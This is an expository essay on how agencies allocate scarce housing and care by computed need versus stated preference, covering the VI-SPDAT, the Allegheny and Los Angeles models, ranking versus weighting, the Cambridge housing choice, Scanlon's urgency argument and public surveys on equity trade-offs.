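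Requiring a clinician's approval can delay help that everyone agrees on. In one case the Inspector-General describes, an older person needed crutches that cost A$50. The rules did not let a GP approve them, so an occupational therapist had to do an assessment, which took three months and brought the total cost to about A$1,800.

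## Housing: priority scores and the choice of a home

American homeless services have too few homes to offer, so agencies rank people by how badly they seem to need one. The rankings depend on health, danger and past homelessness, and hardly at all on where a person wants to live.

### How coordinated entry works

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) pays for much of the country's housing for homeless people through about 400 local planning bodies. In 2012 it began requiring each of them to run a shared assessment system, usually called coordinated entry (HUD, *Qualitative Case Study of the Coordinated Entry for All System*). In its guidance, HUD tells communities to put the most vulnerable people first (National Alliance to End Homelessness, 2022).

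People who come to a shelter or meet an outreach worker answer a questionnaire, and staff enter the answers in a regional database. Those who score high enough go on a waiting list, ranked largely by score. When a home becomes free, a caseworker or "matcher" looks for someone near the top who meets the building's conditions. In Los Angeles, some units accept only veterans or people with HIV (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025, *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*). Los Angeles County had more than 75,000 homeless people in early 2024 and about 22,000 permanent units, most of them occupied.

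Two kinds of housing matter most here. Permanent supportive housing is a subsidised home with support staff and no time limit. Rapid re-housing pays part of the rent and offers some support, both for a limited period.

### Seventeen points

Most communities adopted a questionnaire called the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool, or VI-SPDAT. The consultancy OrgCode and the charity Community Solutions released the first version in 2013, and by 2015 communities in at least 39 states were using it. The second version for single adults, OrgCode and Community Solutions' *Vulnerability Index* (2015), usually takes less than seven minutes, and the interviewer asks for only yes, no or one-word answers.

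| Part | Points available | What earns a point |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | Being 60 or older |
| Housing history | 2 | Sleeping somewhere other than a shelter or similar programme; a year or more of homelessness, or four episodes |
| Risks | 4 | Four or more contacts with hospitals, crisis services, police or jail in six months; violence or self-harm; legal trouble; exploitation or risky behaviour |
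| Daily life | 4 | Debts or no income; no fulfilling activities; trouble with basic needs such as washing; homelessness caused by a broken or abusive relationship |
| Health | 6 | Physical illness; drink or drugs; mental illness; all three together; medicines not taken as prescribed; homelessness caused by abuse or trauma |

A score of 0 to 3 leads to a recommendation of "no housing intervention", 4 to 7 to an assessment for rapid re-housing, and 8 or more to an assessment for permanent supportive housing.

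Each point records that a person has a problem in some area, not how severe it is. In a hypothetical case, a man of 62 has heart failure, no income and a bed in a shelter, and became homeless for the first time eight months ago. He gets three points, one each for his age, his heart and his lack of income, and the form recommends no housing. A second hypothetical man, aged 35, has slept in his car for 14 months since a break-up. Police have moved him on four times in six months, he has an unpaid fine, he owes a friend money, he has nothing to look forward to and he avoids doctors when he is ill. He scores 8 and may well need a home, but a doctor would probably worry more about the first man.

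No scored question covers what sort of home the person would like, or where. The only preference on the form is about a programme for people with HIV or AIDS. The interviewer asks whether a place in one "would be of interest to you", and a yes counts only as a sign of illness, earning the point for physical health. The designers presumably chose this wording so that nobody had to disclose a diagnosis.

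### Whether two interviews give the same score

The score relies on self-report, so it depends on what people are willing to tell a stranger. The form asks whether they exchange sex for money, carry drugs or sell their medication. *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019) quotes an assessor from an earlier Minnesota study who thought some of the questions "even seem incriminating". Another assessor recalled that staff used to advise people to appear to have no problems, because programmes preferred easy tenants; under coordinated entry, hiding problems lowers a person's score.

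Researchers in Utah compared repeated assessments of the same people. Scores agreed better when the same worker did both interviews than when a different worker did the second, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's summary, *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools (SPDATs)* (2025). Agreement also fell over time, most sharply between six months and a year. Some of that fall reflects real changes in people's health and safety, which can be large after a year on the street.

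The same research found low internal reliability, meaning that answers to the separate questions were not strongly correlated. This seems a weaker criticism than it sounds, because a useful checklist of dangers might include some that don't reflect one underlying condition, such as debt and kidney disease. The disagreement between interviewers is a more serious problem, because a single point can decide which kind of housing someone is considered for.

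### What a high score predicts

Petry, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Associations Between the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool and Returns to Homelessness*, used data from OrgCode to follow 11,036 single adults in 16 communities for a year after they left the streets. The figures below are the percentages who returned to homeless services within that year.

| Where the person went | Scored 4 to 7 | Scored 8 or more |
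|---|---|---|
| Permanent supportive housing | 24.1% | 28.9% |
| Rapid re-housing | 14.7% | 56.2% |
| Family | 18.3% | 48.5% |
| A home they found themselves | 15.6% | 58.0% |

The first figure in the table is based on only about 30 people, because communities gave 99.5% of the supportive housing in this sample to people who scored at least 8. Among those high scorers, people in rapid re-housing returned to homelessness about twice as often as people in supportive housing. This fits the idea that high scorers need lasting support, although caseworkers may have sent different kinds of people to each program. Middle scorers did about as well in homes they found for themselves as in rapid re-housing.

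The share of people who come back jumps between scores of 7 and 8. In rapid re-housing, 14.4% of those who scored 7 came back, compared with 48.8% of those who scored 8. The other routes out of homelessness, except supportive housing, show a similar jump at the same point. Vulnerability is unlikely to jump at exactly the score where a better offer begins. Workers who could see that a client was in trouble may have made sure the total reached 8. If so, the score predicts returns partly because it reflects the workers' own judgement.

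The earlier and much smaller *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)*, which used records of 1,495 people, found that the type of housing significantly predicted a return to homeless services but total scores did not. The scores did tend in the expected direction, so the two studies' results may differ mainly because the larger sample could detect a weaker pattern. Even in the larger study, a model that combined people's separate answers with their age, race and type of housing explained very little of the variation in who came back.

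### Lower scores for people of colour

Wilkey and colleagues analysed assessments from Portland, Seattle and Roanoke and found that single adults of colour had 24% lower odds than white adults of scoring 8 or more. They describe this as "32% less likely", but 32% is how much higher white adults' odds were. For example, if 35% of white adults scored 8 or more, about 29% of adults of colour would. The researchers found no significant racial difference among families.

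Race predicted the answers on 11 of the 16 scored items. White adults were more likely to earn the point on eight, and people of colour on three: sleeping outdoors, having no fulfilling activities and being unable to meet basic needs. The item on medicines shows how a gap can arise without anyone intending it. A person earns the point by not taking something a doctor prescribed, so someone who never gets to see a doctor is less likely to earn it. The hospital model that predicted costs had a similar flaw.

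A gap in scores between groups is not enough to show bias, since one group might really have fewer of the problems being scored. The test is whether people with low scores fare better than people with high scores when neither gets help. *Chronically Inaccurate?* (Rehn, 2026) examined this using 57,767 Utah records. People of colour, men, older adults and veterans received lower scores than others, yet people of colour who got no housing had one of the highest rates of return to shelter. This is better evidence than the gap alone that the score understates their need. Petry and colleagues studied only people who had found housing and saw no difference in returns between Black and white people with similar answers. Native Americans had 70% higher odds of returning, but the sample included only 117 of them.

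### The designer gives up the tool

In March 2020 the committees that run coordinated entry in Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, voted to stop using the questionnaire, citing the study by Wilkey and colleagues (Hennepin County, 2020). That December, OrgCode's *The Time Seems Right* proposed that the whole field replace the questionnaire. A month later OrgCode announced that it would stop investing in the tool, and its remaining support was due to last until the end of 2022, according to the Canadian Alliance to End Homelessness (CAEH).

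OrgCode conceded that nobody had designed the questionnaire with racial equity in mind. But it argued that the tool was for triage, that communities were supposed to follow it with a full assessment, and that many had treated the score as the decision and then blamed the score. The form only partly supports this defense. It recommends an assessment for people who score 4 or more but no housing intervention for those who score 3 or less, so a community that followed it had no reason to assess the low scorers further. OrgCode also gave the tool away and required no training, which it later called "potentially a mistake".

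The firm said that whenever it tried to add race or gender to the criteria, advisers told it that doing so would break fair housing law. Any successor will have to deal with this objection.

Some communities kept using the questionnaire after the support ended. Los Angeles commissioned work on a better version, which the USC Center for AI in Society (2023) described. Johnston and colleagues explain that Los Angeles now uses the score to decide who is eligible for supportive housing, but no longer to rank the people who are eligible.

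### Allegheny County's records

In 2020, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, replaced the interview with the Allegheny Housing Assessment, a model that uses government records. It estimates a person's chance of going to jail, staying in a psychiatric hospital or frequently using emergency rooms in the next year. Applicants don't have to describe their worst experiences to a stranger, and they can't raise their score by exaggerating.

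Applicants can't easily give the model new information either. All three outcomes it predicts are contacts with public institutions, so a woman who is very ill but avoids hospitals may be rated low-risk. The old questionnaire gave a point for avoiding help when sick, which a hospital's records can't show. Moon and Guha report in their 2024 review that caseworkers and homeless people, when researchers asked them about the model, doubted whether administrative records suited the purpose and whether these outcomes measured need well.

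In *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) found that the change also did not narrow the gap between the rates at which Black and white clients received services. The old questionnaire had favoured white clients, while the new scores were spread similarly across racial groups. Staff also followed the new scores more closely. The researchers attribute the remaining gap partly to a backup questionnaire for people with incomplete records, and partly to eligibility rules on matters such as chronic homelessness and military service.

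### Reassigning the same beds

Allegheny's model, like the questionnaire, estimates risk rather than the benefit of a home. Amanda Kube, Sanmay Das and Patrick Fowler (2019) studied that benefit in *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes*. They used records from a large American city's homeless system to estimate each household's chance of becoming homeless again under each type of service. They then reassigned services among households that had arrived in the same week to minimize the expected number of returns to homelessness, keeping the number of places in each service the same.

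The reassignment substantially reduced expected returns without adding beds. It also raised the predicted chance of returning for a significant fraction of households, compared with the service they had actually received. A hypothetical example with two households shows why.

| Household | Chance of returning after emergency shelter | Chance of returning after transitional housing |
|---|---|---|
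| The Adams family | 50% | 45% |
| The Brown family | 40% | 20% |

There is one place of each kind. If the Adams family, who are at higher risk either way, get the transitional housing, the expected number of returns to homelessness is 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85. If the Browns get it, the total is 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70. The second assignment prevents more homelessness, but it denies the longer stay to the family at higher risk. The Adams family could fairly complain that they lost the place because the Browns would benefit more from it.

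The estimates could be wrong because caseworkers may have sent families to transitional housing for reasons not recorded in the database. If so, differences between families that existed beforehand would look like effects of the housing.

### Los Angeles puts a price on each kind of housing

*Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, by Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues at the University of Southern California (2023), proposes a similar policy that assigns people to queues as they arrive. The policy estimates a person's chance of staying out of homelessness with each kind of housing and with none. It then makes a deduction for each kind, which reflects how much good the same unit could do for someone else. For example, the deduction might be 8 points for rapid re-housing and 20 for supportive housing. The person joins the queue with the highest result,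 and each queue is first come, first served.

| Applicant | No housing | Rapid re-housing | Supportive housing | Queue joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 60% − 8 = 52 | 75% − 20 = 55 | Supportive housing |
| Second | 55% | 66% − 8 = 58 | 70% − 20 = 50 | Rapid re-housing |
| Third | 20% | 24% − 8 = 16 | 30% − 20 = 10 | None |

The third applicant is the worst off and gets nothing, because no housing on offer is predicted to help him much. Tang and colleagues looked for this in their data and found it was not a problem, because the most vulnerable people also tended to gain the most. Los Angeles may therefore have less conflict between need and benefit than the Kenyan cash programme did.

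The researchers built the policy from assessments made between 2015 and 2017 and simulated it on people assessed in 2018 and 2019. A good outcome meant no recorded return to a shelter or street outreach within two years.

| Assignment | Good outcomes |
|---|---|
| Nobody gets housing | 54.25% |
| What actually happened | 59.46% |
| VI-SPDAT score cutoffs | 59.80% |
| The new policy | 62.53% |
| Perfect knowledge of the future | 63.45% |

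The gain of about 3 percentage points would mean roughly 500 more people a year leaving homelessness. It is also most of the improvement that better matching could achieve. Even a matcher who knew the future would do only 4 points better than the real assignments, because most applicants would still get no housing. Adding a rule that minority groups must receive housing at least as often as white people barely reduced the gain, leaving 62.51% good outcomes. But that version sets different prices for different racial groups, so it might face the same legal objection as OrgCode.

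These results come from a simulation that used models to estimate the outcomes people would have had in housing they never received. The measure of success is also generous, because a person who left the county seems to count as a success. Rahmattalabi, Vayanos and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data*, used a related method and reported gains for homeless young people, including a 7% higher rate of leaving homelessness for Black youth. Their estimates depend on similar assumptions.

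Johnston and colleagues showed the Los Angeles policy to 13 people who influence the area's housing rules, and they were open to such a tool if it was carefully designed and worked alongside human matchers. One attraction is that applicants could learn their place in a queue, whereas Los Angeles now withholds some details of how matching works, partly to stop people from gaming it. The policy would still assign people to queues based on their recorded characteristics. Two of the queues lead to different forms of supportive housing, one tied to a particular building and the other to the tenant, and applicants would have no say in which of the two they joined.

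### What strict ranking does when homes run short

All of these systems need a rule for what happens when there are fewer homes than people. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two simple ones. Under strict ranking, the agency serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, and people in the category where the homes run out have equal chances. Under weighted allocation, each category gets a fixed share. If category i contains nᵢ people and has weight wᵢ, and there are B homes, each person's chance is

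Pᵢ = wᵢB / (nᵢ × the sum of all weights), up to a maximum of 1.

If 40 high-priority people and 60 others are waiting for 30 homes, strict ranking gives each high-priority person a 75% chance of a home and the others no chance. With weights of 60 and 40, the high-priority group gets 18 homes and the others get 12, so the chances are 45% and 20%. Weights of 40 and 60 would match the sizes of the groups and give everyone a 30% chance, the same as a lottery.

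Moon and Guha focus mainly on groups that are spread unevenly across the categories. For example, the 100 applicants might be 50 women, 30 of them high priority, and 50 men, 10 of them high priority.

| Homes | Rule | Women housed | Men housed | Women's chance divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Strict ranking | 80% | 60% | 1.3 |
| 30 | Strict ranking | 45% | 15% | 3.0 |
| 10 | Strict ranking | 15% | 5% | 3.0 |
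| 30 | Weights of 60 and 40 | 35% | 25% | 1.4 |
| 10 | Weights of 60 and 40 | 12% | 8% | 1.4 |

When the number of homes falls from 30 to 10, the gap between women's and men's chances of getting one under strict ranking shrinks from 30 percentage points to 10, but men still have only a third of the women's chance. An official who watched only the gap might think the system had become fairer. Moon and Guha prove that the gap in percentage points is bounded while the ratio between the two chances can become very large, and they suggest that people waiting for a home feel the ratio.

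In the example, the ratio rises to 3 as homes become scarcer and then stays there, because once only high-priority people get homes, cutting the number further reduces women's and men's chances by the same proportion. The paper's appendix gives this result, although the paper describes the disparity as one that can grow without limit as resources become scarce. The ratio becomes very large only if one group is almost absent from the top category. If only one of the 40 people in that category were a man, women would have 39 times the men's chance. Scarcity exposes an imbalance already present in the ranking, so a biased score does the most relative harm where there are fewest homes.

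Moon and Guha use shelter data from Toronto to calculate who would be housed if there were homes for 5% of people and families ranked above single adults. They find that 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of others would be housed, so refugee claimants' chance is about 26% higher. Weights of 70 and 30 would cut the difference to 13%.

None of this shows that weighting is better. In the first example, strict ranking leaves 10 high-priority people without a home, while weighting leaves 22. If high-priority people would come to serious harm without a home, leaving 12 more of them unhoused is a strong objection to smoothing the percentages. But if the score barely distinguishes the groups, as the evidence on the VI-SPDAT suggests for people near a cutoff, refusing everyone below the line is much harder to defend.

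### Choosing a building in Cambridge

Ordinary public housing is open to people on low incomes whether or not they are homeless, and applicants' own choices often partly determine who gets which home. Rahmattalabi and colleagues point out that how badly people need a home affects which buildings they apply to and which offers they accept.

Daniel Waldinger (2021) measured what those choices are worth in *Targeting In-Kind Transfers Through Market Design*, using waiting-list records from Cambridge, Massachusetts. Applicants there could choose among developments, and the popular ones had longer waits. An applicant who chose a longer wait for a building showed how much more she valued it, much as a food bank's bid shows how much it values a load of cereal. Waldinger used these choices to estimate how applicants would respond to other rules.

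Suppose a woman is sleeping in her car and a man is staying in his sister's crowded flat. Under a rule without choice, the agency offers each applicant the next vacancy, wherever it is, and removes anyone who refuses. The man turns down a flat an hour from his job and loses his place. The woman accepts it because almost anything is better than the car. The flat goes to the person in greater need without a questionnaire, but only because the rule makes the offer unattractive. If applicants can choose, the man waits for a flat near his work. He gets a home that suits him, but the city then has one fewer home for people in the woman's position.

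Waldinger found that removing choice in Cambridge would direct more homes to applicants with greater need but lower tenants' welfare by more than 30%. He concluded that only a strong preference for redistribution could justify this. As with the Kenyan grants, an agency might reasonably have that preference, especially if the people it would otherwise miss are sleeping outside.

The conflict between computed needs and stated wants is sharpest where agencies can sort applicants only by whether they wait or refuse offers. An agency that already ranks applicants by need could use the score to decide who goes first, then let that person choose among several vacancies. It would need several vacancies at once, which would be hard in Los Angeles.

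### Why offers fail

Homeless people turn down some offers of housing, and others never reach them. For *Recent Trends Among the Unsheltered in Three Los Angeles Neighborhoods* (2022), Jason Ward and colleagues at the research institute RAND surveyed people living on the street in Hollywood, Skid Row and Venice. The great majority wanted housing. Most would have accepted a private room or a flat of their own, but far fewer would have accepted a bed in a group shelter. People commonly said they had not moved indoors because nobody had got back to them after an earlier contact, because the place lacked privacy or because it did not seem safe.

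The first of these reasons, that staff cannot find the person, has nothing to do with preference. The VI-SPDAT ends with questions about where and at what time of day to look for them, and whether staff may take a photograph to help. Even so, Petry and colleagues had to leave out 1,488 people whom services had lost track of after the first interview. An agency that records a missed phone call as a refusal will mistake people its staff could not find for people who don't want housing.

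The other reasons concern the type of housing, and a few questions at the first interview could have anticipated them. Communities are invited to add their own questions to the interview form, which suggests topics such as mobility problems and legal restrictions on where a person may live. They could add a question about which places the person would refuse and why. The answers need not change anyone's score, but they would keep a matcher from offering a room with shared bathrooms to a woman who has already said she won't live with strangers, and the home would go sooner to someone who would take it.

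Surveys like this one can also overstate how many people would refuse shelter. Refusing in an interview has no consequences, and some people who do so would accept the same bed on a cold night.

### Asking a language model who comes first

A language model could in principle read everything a caseworker has written about a person, including the reasons for a refusal. Tests so far have set narrower tasks. *Street-Level AI*, a 2025 study by Pokharel and colleagues, for example, had models choose between pairs of homeless households and found that their rankings were unstable. The researchers ran the models on their own machines to keep people's records confidential.

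The same study found that the models' choices between pairs of households broadly resembled those of lay people. That resemblance does not make the choices right, because lay people disagree about whether to favour the household at greater risk. It is also compatible with the unstable rankings. Most people and models will agree that a family sleeping in a car should come before a single adult with a safe sofa to sleep on, but an agency's waiting list consists largely of people whose records look much alike, and a small change in the model's answer can move one of them many places.

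The team's 2026 follow-up tested only families of models that anyone can download. The strongest commercial models may be more consistent, and the same checks could test that. But even if a model put the same household first every time, the caseworker would still need to know whether it had chosen the family in most danger or the one most likely to do well. Asking a model only who should have priority doesn't tell it which of these the agency wants.

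## When a computed need should outweigh a stated want

An agency that tells a model to put the family in most danger first has already decided that danger counts for more than what either family asks for. Agencies rarely argue for that decision. The argument behind it would go roughly like this:

1. People whose basic needs go unmet suffer serious harm, whatever they happen to want.
2. A person's claim on a shared resource depends on the harm she would suffer without it, and a stronger desire adds nothing to the claim.
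3. A model's score tracks need better than people's requests do.
4. So the model should decide.

The argument works much better for deciding who comes first than for deciding what kind of help someone gets.

### Harm that does not depend on wanting

Few people would deny the first premise in the case of the man with diabetes who refuses insulin. But officials partly choose the threshold for serious harm, and if they can change it when tax revenue falls, the computed need partly reflects what they were willing to pay for.

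One reply is that people can disagree about where the line for need falls and still agree about everyone far below it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel thinks the disagreement about well-being is fairly narrow, because most people accept that well-being has core elements. An agency can put people with nowhere to sleep ahead of people with a draughty flat without settling how often someone should have a bath.

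That reply is sound, but it defends the premise mainly in cases that nobody disputes. Most people who appeal are asking for a few more hours or points. The premise supports counting harm when an agency sets a cutoff, but it doesn't justify setting the cutoff at 18 points instead of 15.

### The man who would go hungry for a monument

In *Preference and urgency* (1975), T. M. Scanlon imagines a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon argues that although the man wants the monument more than food, his claim on other people for help building it is weaker than a claim for help getting enough to eat, even if both would require the same sacrifice from them. He calls a standard for comparing such claims subjective if it uses only the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. He finds that subjective standards rank the urgency of claims in ways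 that conflict sharply with most people's intuitions.

Expensive tastes cause the same problem. Suppose two men receive the same food allowance. One is content with lentils, while the other has trained himself to enjoy only good steak. An agency that tried to make them equally satisfied would have to give the second man more, leaving less for people who never developed such a taste. An objective standard gives both men enough to eat well.

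However, some costly wants are not tastes that a person could drop. A kosher diet may cost more than the cheapest adequate diet, and an observant woman would go hungry if an agency treated it as a mere taste and didn't cover the difference. The premise can allow for her for that reason. The monument builder may be just as devout, but he would still have enough to eat if nobody paid for his monument.

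Scanlon had doubts about his own position. He thought people do use objective standards, but that the reasons for doing so "seem inconclusive and possibly circular". Most people call hunger urgent because nutrition is on their list of important things, and they put it there because hunger seems urgent, whereas the believer would write a different list.

An agency can give a more modest reason for putting food before this man's monument. Taxpayers of many religions and none pay for its programme, and nearly all of them have reason to want protection against hunger, while few have any reason to fund the monument. The agency can use this to decide what it can fairly ask strangers to pay for. It can't conclude that food matters more than the monument in the man's own life, and he may be right that it doesn't.

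Scanlon's case therefore bears mainly on how strong the man's claim is, and much less on how he may use what he gets. Suppose he is poor enough to receive $40 a month from a cash programme, the same as his neighbours, and he spends it on stone. He has taken nothing extra from anyone. Other people could object only if they had given the money specifically to prevent hunger.

### Weighing a score against a request

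Even if a score tracks need better than a request does, the request may still be worth something. Suppose a woman truly needs N hours of home care a week. Her score S and her request R each equal N plus an error. Assume that both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero, and that the errors are independent of each other. The score's errors have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 2 hours, and the request's a standard deviation of 4. The agency combines the two as

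estimate = wS + (1 − w)R.

The average squared error of this estimate is 4w² + 16(1 − w)², which is smallest when

w = 16 / (4 + 16) = 0.8.

If her score is 20 hours and she asks for 30, the best estimate is 22. The errors in that estimate have a standard deviation of about 1.8 hours, compared with 2 for the score alone. An agency that ignored requests under these conditions would therefore estimate need less accurately, even though requests are twice as noisy as the score.

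Real requests often break those conditions, and the right weight then changes.

| What happens | Calculation | Weight on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both measures are unbiased and independent | 16 / (4 + 16) | 0.80 |
| Half of applicants ask for 5 hours too many and half for 5 too few | 41 / (4 + 41) | 0.91 |
| The score misses 3 hours of need for everyone in some group | 16 / (13 + 16) | 0.55 |
| The two errors have a correlation of 0.5 | (16 − 4) / (4 + 16 − 8) | 1.00 |

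In the second row, exaggeration and modesty add 5², or 25, to the request's squared error. In the third row, the gap in the score adds 3², or 9, to the score's squared error. Nebraska's case-mix index may have a gap like this for people whose parents care for them unpaid. If so, a rule that gave the score a weight of 0.8 would give them too little care by an average of 0.8 × 3, or 2.4, hours.

The last row is probably the most realistic. Many scores come from the same interview as the request, and a proud man who tells the assessor he can dress himself will also ask for little help. At a correlation of 0.5, his request gives the agency no information beyond the score. The agency would learn more from someone else who knows him, or from watching him dress.

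Exaggeration does less damage if everyone exaggerates by the same known amount, because the agency can subtract it. But if everyone asks for 5 hours too many and the agency doesn't notice, the 0.8 rule gives each person an extra hour on average. The squared error is then 4.2, slightly worse than the 4 the agency would get by ignoring requests.

Applicants may also learn the rule. Someone who wants 5 more hours can then ask for 25 more, since 0.2 × 25 = 5. If most people do this and the agency responds by subtracting 25 hours from every request, an honest applicant loses 5 hours. Differences in the size of requests would then mostly reflect who knew the formula.

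Applicants may know things that no record contains, which is a reason to give weight to their requests. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), a study of a food charity, gives such knowledge as one reason to involve people in designing algorithms. The arithmetic partly supports giving weight to requests, because information missing from the score is what would make a request's errors independent of the score's. But an agency can often use this information better by asking applicants for facts, which an assessor can check, than by asking for a total number of hours.

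Agencies also don't know the two standard deviations, because measuring them requires knowing people's true needs, which neither the score nor the request provides. In Indonesia, the government's formula matched measured consumption better than neighbours' rankings did, but the rankings were closer to people's own view of how poor they were. Whether the third premise is true there depends on whether true need is defined by measured consumption or by people's own view.

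### A preference about form is not a bad measurement

The 0.8 rule combines two estimates of the same quantity, so it doesn't apply when a model recommends a ground-floor bedroom for the woman who cannot climb her stairs and she would rather have a stairlift. A bedroom and a stairlift can't be averaged. Her preference shows which option suits the way she lives. It is not a second estimate of her need, so a more accurate estimate of that need would not make her preference count for less.

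Someone should correct any mistaken belief she has about stairlifts. The agency also has to consider whether her reasons give her a claim to the extra money if the stairlift costs $3,000 more than the move, since that money could pay for someone else's care. It could offer her the cost of the cheaper option and let her pay the difference, but that wouldn't help a person without savings.

Allocation is harder when everyone prefers the same thing. Most applicants would like the flat near the station, and if the agency asks how much they care, they will all say they care a great deal. *Who Cares More?*, a working paper on allocating goods such as public housing and medical appointments, finds that when only the applicants know how strongly they feel, the best possible allocation always gives some of them a lottery between high-ranked and low-ranked options.

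An agency could test how strongly people want the best flat by letting each person choose between a decent flat for certain and an even chance of the best flat or the worst. Those who want the best flat intensely will take the gamble, and they gain nothing by lying. But the choice doesn't measure how much anyone needs it. A mother who can't risk the worst flat would take the decent one, however much the best flat would help her children.

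### When willingness to pay is a poor guide

Economists usually measure how much someone wants something by what they would pay for it. In *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023) asked when a public agency that cares about inequality should ignore that measure. In their model, a person who would pay r for the best version of a good gets a benefit of rq − t from a version of quality q at price t. That benefit counts toward social welfare with a weight λ, which is higher for people in greater hardship. The agency cannot see λ, but it can observe a label, such as low income, and learn r from what people buy.

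Asking people about their hardship would fail because, if the agency offered better terms to those who expected to earn little in future, everyone would say they did. Akbarpour and colleagues show that no set of prices and allocations can get people to report λ honestly, because two people with the same r want the same things even if their hardship differs. The agency therefore has to infer λ from the label and r. Checking people's statements against records would help, but in the model that means having a better label.

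Two examples illustrate how an agency might infer need from willingness to pay. Suppose one person would pay $500,000 for a house in a pleasant neighbourhood and another only $50,000. Without other information, the second person is most likely poorer, so the low offer is a sign of need. If one person would pay $10 for a cinema ticket and another $1, the first probably just wants to see the film more. Willingness to pay is therefore a poor guide to allocation when the good is expensive and essential, and a reasonable one when the good is cheap and a matter of taste. If the agency also knew that both house buyers had the same income, the low offer would be weaker evidence of hardship, though it might still reflect an illness or an insecure job.

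According to the model, an agency should give some of the goods away, or sell them by lottery below the market price, in two situations. The first is when the label identifies a group whose welfare counts for more than the agency's revenue, everyone in the group wants the good at least a little, and the agency can't give the group cash. The second is when low offers within a group strongly suggest hardship, as they might for an important medical treatment.

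Suppose, as in a special case in the paper, that poor applicants' willingness to pay for the best available home is spread evenly between $500 and $1,500 a month, and that the agency cannot give them money. If the agency values a dollar in their hands as much as a dollar of its own revenue, it should sell every home. If it values their dollar at 1.2 times its own, it should give the lower-quality half of the homes by free lottery to the half of applicants who would pay least, and sell the rest below market price. At 1.5 times, it should give every home away. A moderate concern for the poor therefore supports a mix of free and paid homes, while giving free homes to everyone eligible requires a stronger concern.

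Akbarpour and colleagues think the model supports giving everyone eligible the same free food benefit, because eligible households are all fairly poor and differ little in what they could pay. This reasoning fits public housing less well, because in some countries about a third of households qualify for housing assistance, and some of them could pay a lot. The case for allocating homes by lottery weakens further if the agency can give cash to eligible people, since it could sell at least the best homes and share out the proceeds.

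The model supports the second premise of the argument for computed need, because it gives a formal reason not to let the highest bidder win. It is less useful in the case of the woman who wants to live near her brother, because people in the model all agree on which homes are better and differ only in how much they would pay for quality. The model therefore leaves out the preferences about form that an agency has most reason to respect. It also takes the weights λ as given, but someone has to choose them.

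### From a good estimate to a decision

Suppose a score really does estimate need better than requests do. It still doesn't follow that the model should decide everything.

An agency that refuses the woman 30 hours of care because other people need it more is acting for their sake, so the refusal isn't paternalistic. If it gives her 20 hours but forbids her to use any of them for cooking, because washing would be better for her, it is overruling her for her own good. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the agency would still object if her choice took nothing away from anyone else.

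Defenders of the stricter rule can point out that bad choices often burden other people. A man who turns down a handrail and breaks his hip will need a hospital bed. This is a fair reason to urge him to take the handrail, but as a general principle it would let an agency control nearly everything its clients do. Richer people who ski or drink also need hospital beds, and nobody asks them to give up those choices first. The case for overruling someone is stronger when she cannot understand the decision, for example because of advanced dementia, but even then her reactions are evidence of what distresses her.

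A score that is right on average can still be badly wrong about one person, which is the main reason for letting a human override it. Whoever chooses between preventing the most danger and producing the largest gains is also acting on a want, though it concerns which rule to use rather than anyone's own share.

### Asking the public about a rule

GetCalFresh, an online service run by the non-profit Code for America, helps Californians apply for food stamps. It spends about $400 a day on Google search ads in San Diego, where 23% of adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish. Spanish speakers cost more to reach, and with the default settings they made up only about 7% of the people who applied through the ads.

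*Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues, 2023) measured what different budgets would achieve. The third row below applies its method to the budget that would match the 23% share.

| Budget spent on Spanish advertisements | English-speaking applicants a day | Spanish-speaking applicants a day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 3 | 39 |
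| 20% | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| About 42% | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| All | 7 | 13 | 20 |

The paper describes this trade-off as six English speakers for each extra Spanish speaker, but the totals imply about three.

The researchers then asked 1,532 American Democrats and Republicans to choose between pairs of budgets, with trade-offs based on real costs for some and invented costs for others. With the real costs, an estimated 26% to 27% of Democrats and 46% to 48% of Republicans preferred the budget that produced the most applications, so most people in both parties would accept fewer applications in total to reach more Spanish speakers. GetCalFresh has since changed its spending to bring the Spanish-speaking share close to 23%.

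The result reversed when the survey asked respondents to choose between helping one Spanish speaker and helping three or six English speakers. Most people in both parties chose the English speakers. Koenecke and colleagues reply that the charity was choosing a budget, not picking individuals, so the first set of questions is closer to the real decision. That seems right, but the reversal also means that whoever writes the question has a lot of influence over what "the public" wants. *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs* (2023) similarly describes such judgements as mostly intuitive and likely to depend on how people receive the information.

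It also matters whom researchers ask. This survey was in English and did not specifically seek out people on food stamps, although some took part. A majority can also be prejudiced. In the versions where English speakers were the more expensive group to reach, Republicans were still the most likely to favour recruiting as many English speakers as possible, though most Republicans did not. If most respondents had favoured this, GetCalFresh would have had good reason to ignore them, since their preference would not have changed who needed help. Scanlon gives the same reason for not funding the monument.

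Researchers can also ask people for the weights directly. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) asked Mexican computer users to divide money between households that differed in one respect, such as income or age, and to weigh cash against education and child health. An agency could use such answers in a scoring rule if it also checked whether poor people without computers would answer differently.

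### Letting stakeholders vote on who gets the food

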